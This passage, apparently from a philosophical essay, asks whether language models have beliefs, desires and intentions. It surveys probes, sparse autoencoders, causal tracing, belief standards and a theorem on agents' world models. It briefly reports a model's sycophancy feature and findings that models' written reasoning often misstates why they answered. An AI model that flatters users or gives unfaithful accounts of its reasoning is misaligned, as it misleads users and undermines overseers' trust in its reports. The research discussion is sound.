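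In early 2025 he assessed four existing methods, including *causal tracing*. In 2022, Meng and colleagues studied a model that completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They scrambled the activity produced by the words "The Eiffel Tower", then restored it in one place at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. Apart from the last layer before the output, a middle layer mattered most. After they retrained that layer, the model's output placed the tower in Rome and included advice to fly there to see it.

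This looks like changing a single belief, but Chalmers takes two facts as signs that the method had not found a robust belief. The altered model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and the method showed that the model handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. The separate handling of "cheese" and "fromage" is less worrying, since a person can also have beliefs about cheese without connecting them with the word "fromage".

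A *probe* is a small program trained to detect from a network's activity whether something is the case. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello, and their probes could detect which squares held black tiles. When they changed the activity for "black tile on e4" to that for "white tile on e4", the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence than the probe's success alone, because a probe can pick up a correlation that the network never uses. In 2024, Feng and colleagues used one probe for names, another for countries and a third to match names with countries, which let them recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should detect, and they need examples where they already know the truth. It is also unclear how to build a probe for goals.

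A *sparse autoencoder* redescribes a network's activity using a far larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will stand for one thing. Researchers do not have to specify those things in advance. The best-known study, from 2024, used up to 34 million units to describe the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with around 100 active at a time. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its activity, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But a bridge is not something one can believe. Another unit was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that this may not even show that the model has the concept of sycophancy, let alone the goal of flattering people, because a person can be a sycophant without having either.

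The fourth method is to read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. This reasoning is already in sentences, and it sometimes mentions goals and probabilities. But Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that it was often wrong about why a model had given its answer, and it is also likely to leave a lot out. It is evidence that may be wrong, like the poisoner's own account of her motive.

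### Four standards for an inner belief

One can find out how likely a person thinks something is by offering bets, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They count such a state as more like a belief the better it meets four standards:

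- *Accuracy*: it marks sentences correctly on subjects where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it marks a sentence and its negation oppositely, handles words such as "and" correctly, and treats paraphrases alike.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it as one relies on a belief.

A state in a model must meet more than one standard to count as a belief. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true, with over 80 per cent accuracy on a set of common facts. Herrmann and Levinstein report that accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so the probes had been detecting something other than truth. Coherence alone is not enough either, because a state that tracks what most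 Westerners believe could be about as coherent as one that tracks what is true.

One can test whether a model uses a representation by changing whether it is marked as true or false and checking whether the model's output changes. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards *false* makes the model recommend a newspaper instead, that is evidence that the representation guides its advice.

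Uniformity has been the hardest standard to assess. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that a model could represent truth differently for positive and negative sentences about cities. According to Friedman and Duede's *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), Bürger and colleagues have since explained such results by two patterns of activity, one that tracks truth in general, including on new topics, and one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. This suggests that the model represents truth fairly uniformly, but not as simply as researchers had hoped.

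The standards also need to allow for opacity. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same mark. But if a model has never encountered the information that Clark Kent is Superman, marking "Superman can fly" as true and "Clark Kent can fly" as false is inaccurate but not incoherent. Lewis's principle of charity, which concerns what someone could reasonably believe on their evidence, handles this case better than a standard of accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that reasonableness may be more appealing philosophically, but they chose accuracy because it is easier to test.

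They also admit that many accounts of belief do not require inner representations, and they defend uniformity mainly because it makes a model's beliefs easier to find. If no inner state met the standards, they would think it unhelpful to say that the model had beliefs. An interpretationist would disagree if assuming that the model had beliefs still made good sense of its behaviour.

### Why behaviour matters too

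Friedman and Duede object that many states could meet the four standards without being beliefs. A lawyer can *accept* that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. During the trial, this acceptance guides what she does and has to fit with the other things she accepts. But what people accept depends on what is at stake, whereas beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings. One therefore has to observe a system in many situations to tell which state it is in.

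Friedman and Duede draw a comparison with neuroscience, where John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. One has to see birds flap their wings before one can ask what feathers contribute. For a language model, Friedman and Duede would vary the training, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can still access.

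Herrmann and Levinstein examined the model's internal states partly because its behaviour was so limited. Models that search the web, write programs and send emails have less limited behaviour, but observing it does not replace examining their internal states. Researchers could combine the two methods by observing a model's behaviour in situations that differ only in their stakes, and running the same probe in each to check whether the state that marks a sentence as true changes. This would test the distinction between belief and acceptance more directly than either method alone.

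The same combination would help with intention. When a language model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find features that represent a possible last word before the model has written the rest of the line. The philosopher Williams asked whether these features could be intentions in Bratman's sense. One reason for doubt was that a rhyme the model did not choose could still influence the line. Friedman and Duede answer that people also keep a plan B in mind and shape plan A so that they can switch. Testing whether the model does this would require blocking the first rhyme partway through the line and seeing whether the second takes over smoothly.

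### Recovering a model of the world from choices

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start only from an agent's behaviour and prove, roughly, that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its surroundings.

They assume that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. An action taken in a given state always has the same probability of leading to a given next state. The agent chooses its actions based on the goal it receives. A goal can have several steps, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or it can offer alternatives. A goal's *depth*, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if its chance of achieving any goal up to depth *n*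 is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof shows how to work out the probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pulling a lever releases a ball with a probability of 0.3, which we do not know. We give a robot a goal with two alternatives. It must pull the lever ten times and get either at most *r* balls or more than *r*, and its first move commits it to one of these:

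- If *r* is 2, the chance of at most two balls is 0.38 and the chance of more is 0.62, so the best choice is "more".
- If *r* is 3, the chance of at most three balls is 0.65 and the chance of more is 0.35, so the best choice is "at most".

A perfect robot therefore switches when *r* reaches 3, which tells us that the lever works about three times in ten. Longer series of pulls give a more exact answer. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, the theorem guarantees that:

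- |*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

With *P* = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error is at most about 0.07. With *n* = 10,001, it is at most about 0.007.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals all concern the next moment need not contain such a model. It must know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely each one is to work. In a test with a random world of 20 states and five actions, the probabilities recovered from their trained agents were accurate on average, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that cannot see everything about their surroundings and to agents that choose partly at random. For the second kind, the proof requires a failure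 rate below one half.

The theorem's procedure uses only the agent's choices, so any two agents that choose alike contain the same model in this sense, however they work inside. That would include a version of Block's machine that looked up its moves in an enormous list. Richens and colleagues say that they have not shown how an agent uses the model, or whether it plans with it. The theorem therefore does not show that capable agents must have beliefs as separate inner states, and it fits the view that beliefs are patterns in behaviour at least as well.

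It also concerns agents that are mostly right about their world, while explanations by belief are especially useful when someone is wrong, as Oedipus was. Richens and colleagues point out that the same procedure recovers an agent's model, even a false one, if the agent does well by that model's standards, but this assumes that the agent has a model.

The theorem barely addresses desire, because the experimenter supplies the goals. One can work out what to do from a goal and a model of the world, or infer a goal from a model and someone's actions, as people did with the student looking for lunch. Richens and colleagues add the third case, inferring the model from the goal and the actions. Each inference requires two of the three, so actions alone are compatible with different combinations of belief and desire. A test like Ward and colleagues', which checks whether an agent changes course when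 an outcome is already guaranteed, is more informative about goals, but it also doesn't establish that the agent stores its goals separately from its knowledge.

### The dispute about language models

Some philosophers and computer scientists deny that language models believe anything. In 2022, Murray Shanahan argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences of words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that Shanahan confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and people came to track the truth partly because it helped them do so. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict words.

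In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, since nothing connects its words to the world. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reply with a view of reference like Putnam's, on which what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community. If that view is right, a model that learned its words from people may refer to what they refer to.

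Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked whether language models are more like libraries, which only pass on what people have written, or more like librarians. They thought the comparison with libraries had difficulty explaining how a model can make up a new name that seems to refer to something, although no person has used it that way. One explanation is that the model intended the name to refer to that thing. On an interpretationist view, it could have such an intention if beliefs, desires and intentions explained its behaviour well enough, whether or not each was a separate state inside it.

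Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models have inner representations according to several leading theories of representation. But Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence unclear on whether models use these representations as people use beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever argue that language models have desires as well. They start from a list of what desires typically involve. Someone who wants something tends to do what they think will bring it about, to be pleased when it seems to have happened, and to notice information about it. On their view, a system has a desire if it meets enough of these conditions. This resembles Schwitzgebel's account of belief and does not require a separate inner state for each desire. Cappelen and Dever also argue that studying a model's mechanisms is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding its mental states.

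The evidence that language models have beliefs is stronger than the evidence that they have desires. A model that gives the same correct answer however the question is worded, and uses that answer when giving advice, is doing much of what a believer does. Its apparent desires are less stable, because it can write as a miser in one conversation and a philanthropist in the next. Anyone who attributes desires to it based on its behaviour must say which of these patterns belong to the model and which to the character. Agents that pursue one goal through a long series of obstacles are a better test of whether models have desires.

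### Telling two goals apart

Alice's case suggests an experiment. Suppose researchers train a robot to visit a room both to collect messages and to recharge, and either goal alone would be enough to send it there. For each goal, they find a separate inner state that seems to represent it. On one run the robot goes to the room, and the researchers want to know why.

Researchers could repeat the run with the robot's message goal switched off. If the robot still goes, this does not show that it was ignoring the messages the first time, because the recharging goal may have taken over. This is Stich's objection to Clark. But the researchers can also check the record of the first run. If only the message state was active when the robot chose, and its effects can be traced from there to the movement, then the robot went to collect messages, and its separate desire to recharge played no part. This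 result would show that an artificial network can have what Ramsey and colleagues thought their network lacked, though not that human brains have it.

Researchers should also be able to change a system's beliefs without changing its desires, and vice versa. Changing a robot's belief about where a key is from box A to box B should make it look in box B, whatever it wants the key for. If the robot is changed so that it no longer wants the key, it should stop looking but still tell someone else where the key is. A similar experiment could create a Frege case by teaching a model about one person under two names, without linking the names, and then changing what it believes under one of them. If its beliefs under the other name stay the same until it learns that both names belong to one person, it has separate states for two ways of thinking of that person.

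The experiments might instead find an agent whose behaviour fits beliefs and desires in every situation tested, although each attempt to change one attitude disturbs many unrelated ones. Dennett would call it a believer, and the explanation "it went there because it wanted to recharge" would still help people predict what it did next. But if it had two goals that were each enough to produce an action, and nothing inside it distinguished acting on one from acting on the other, there would be no answer to the question people ask about Alice and the poisoner, which is which one they acted on.
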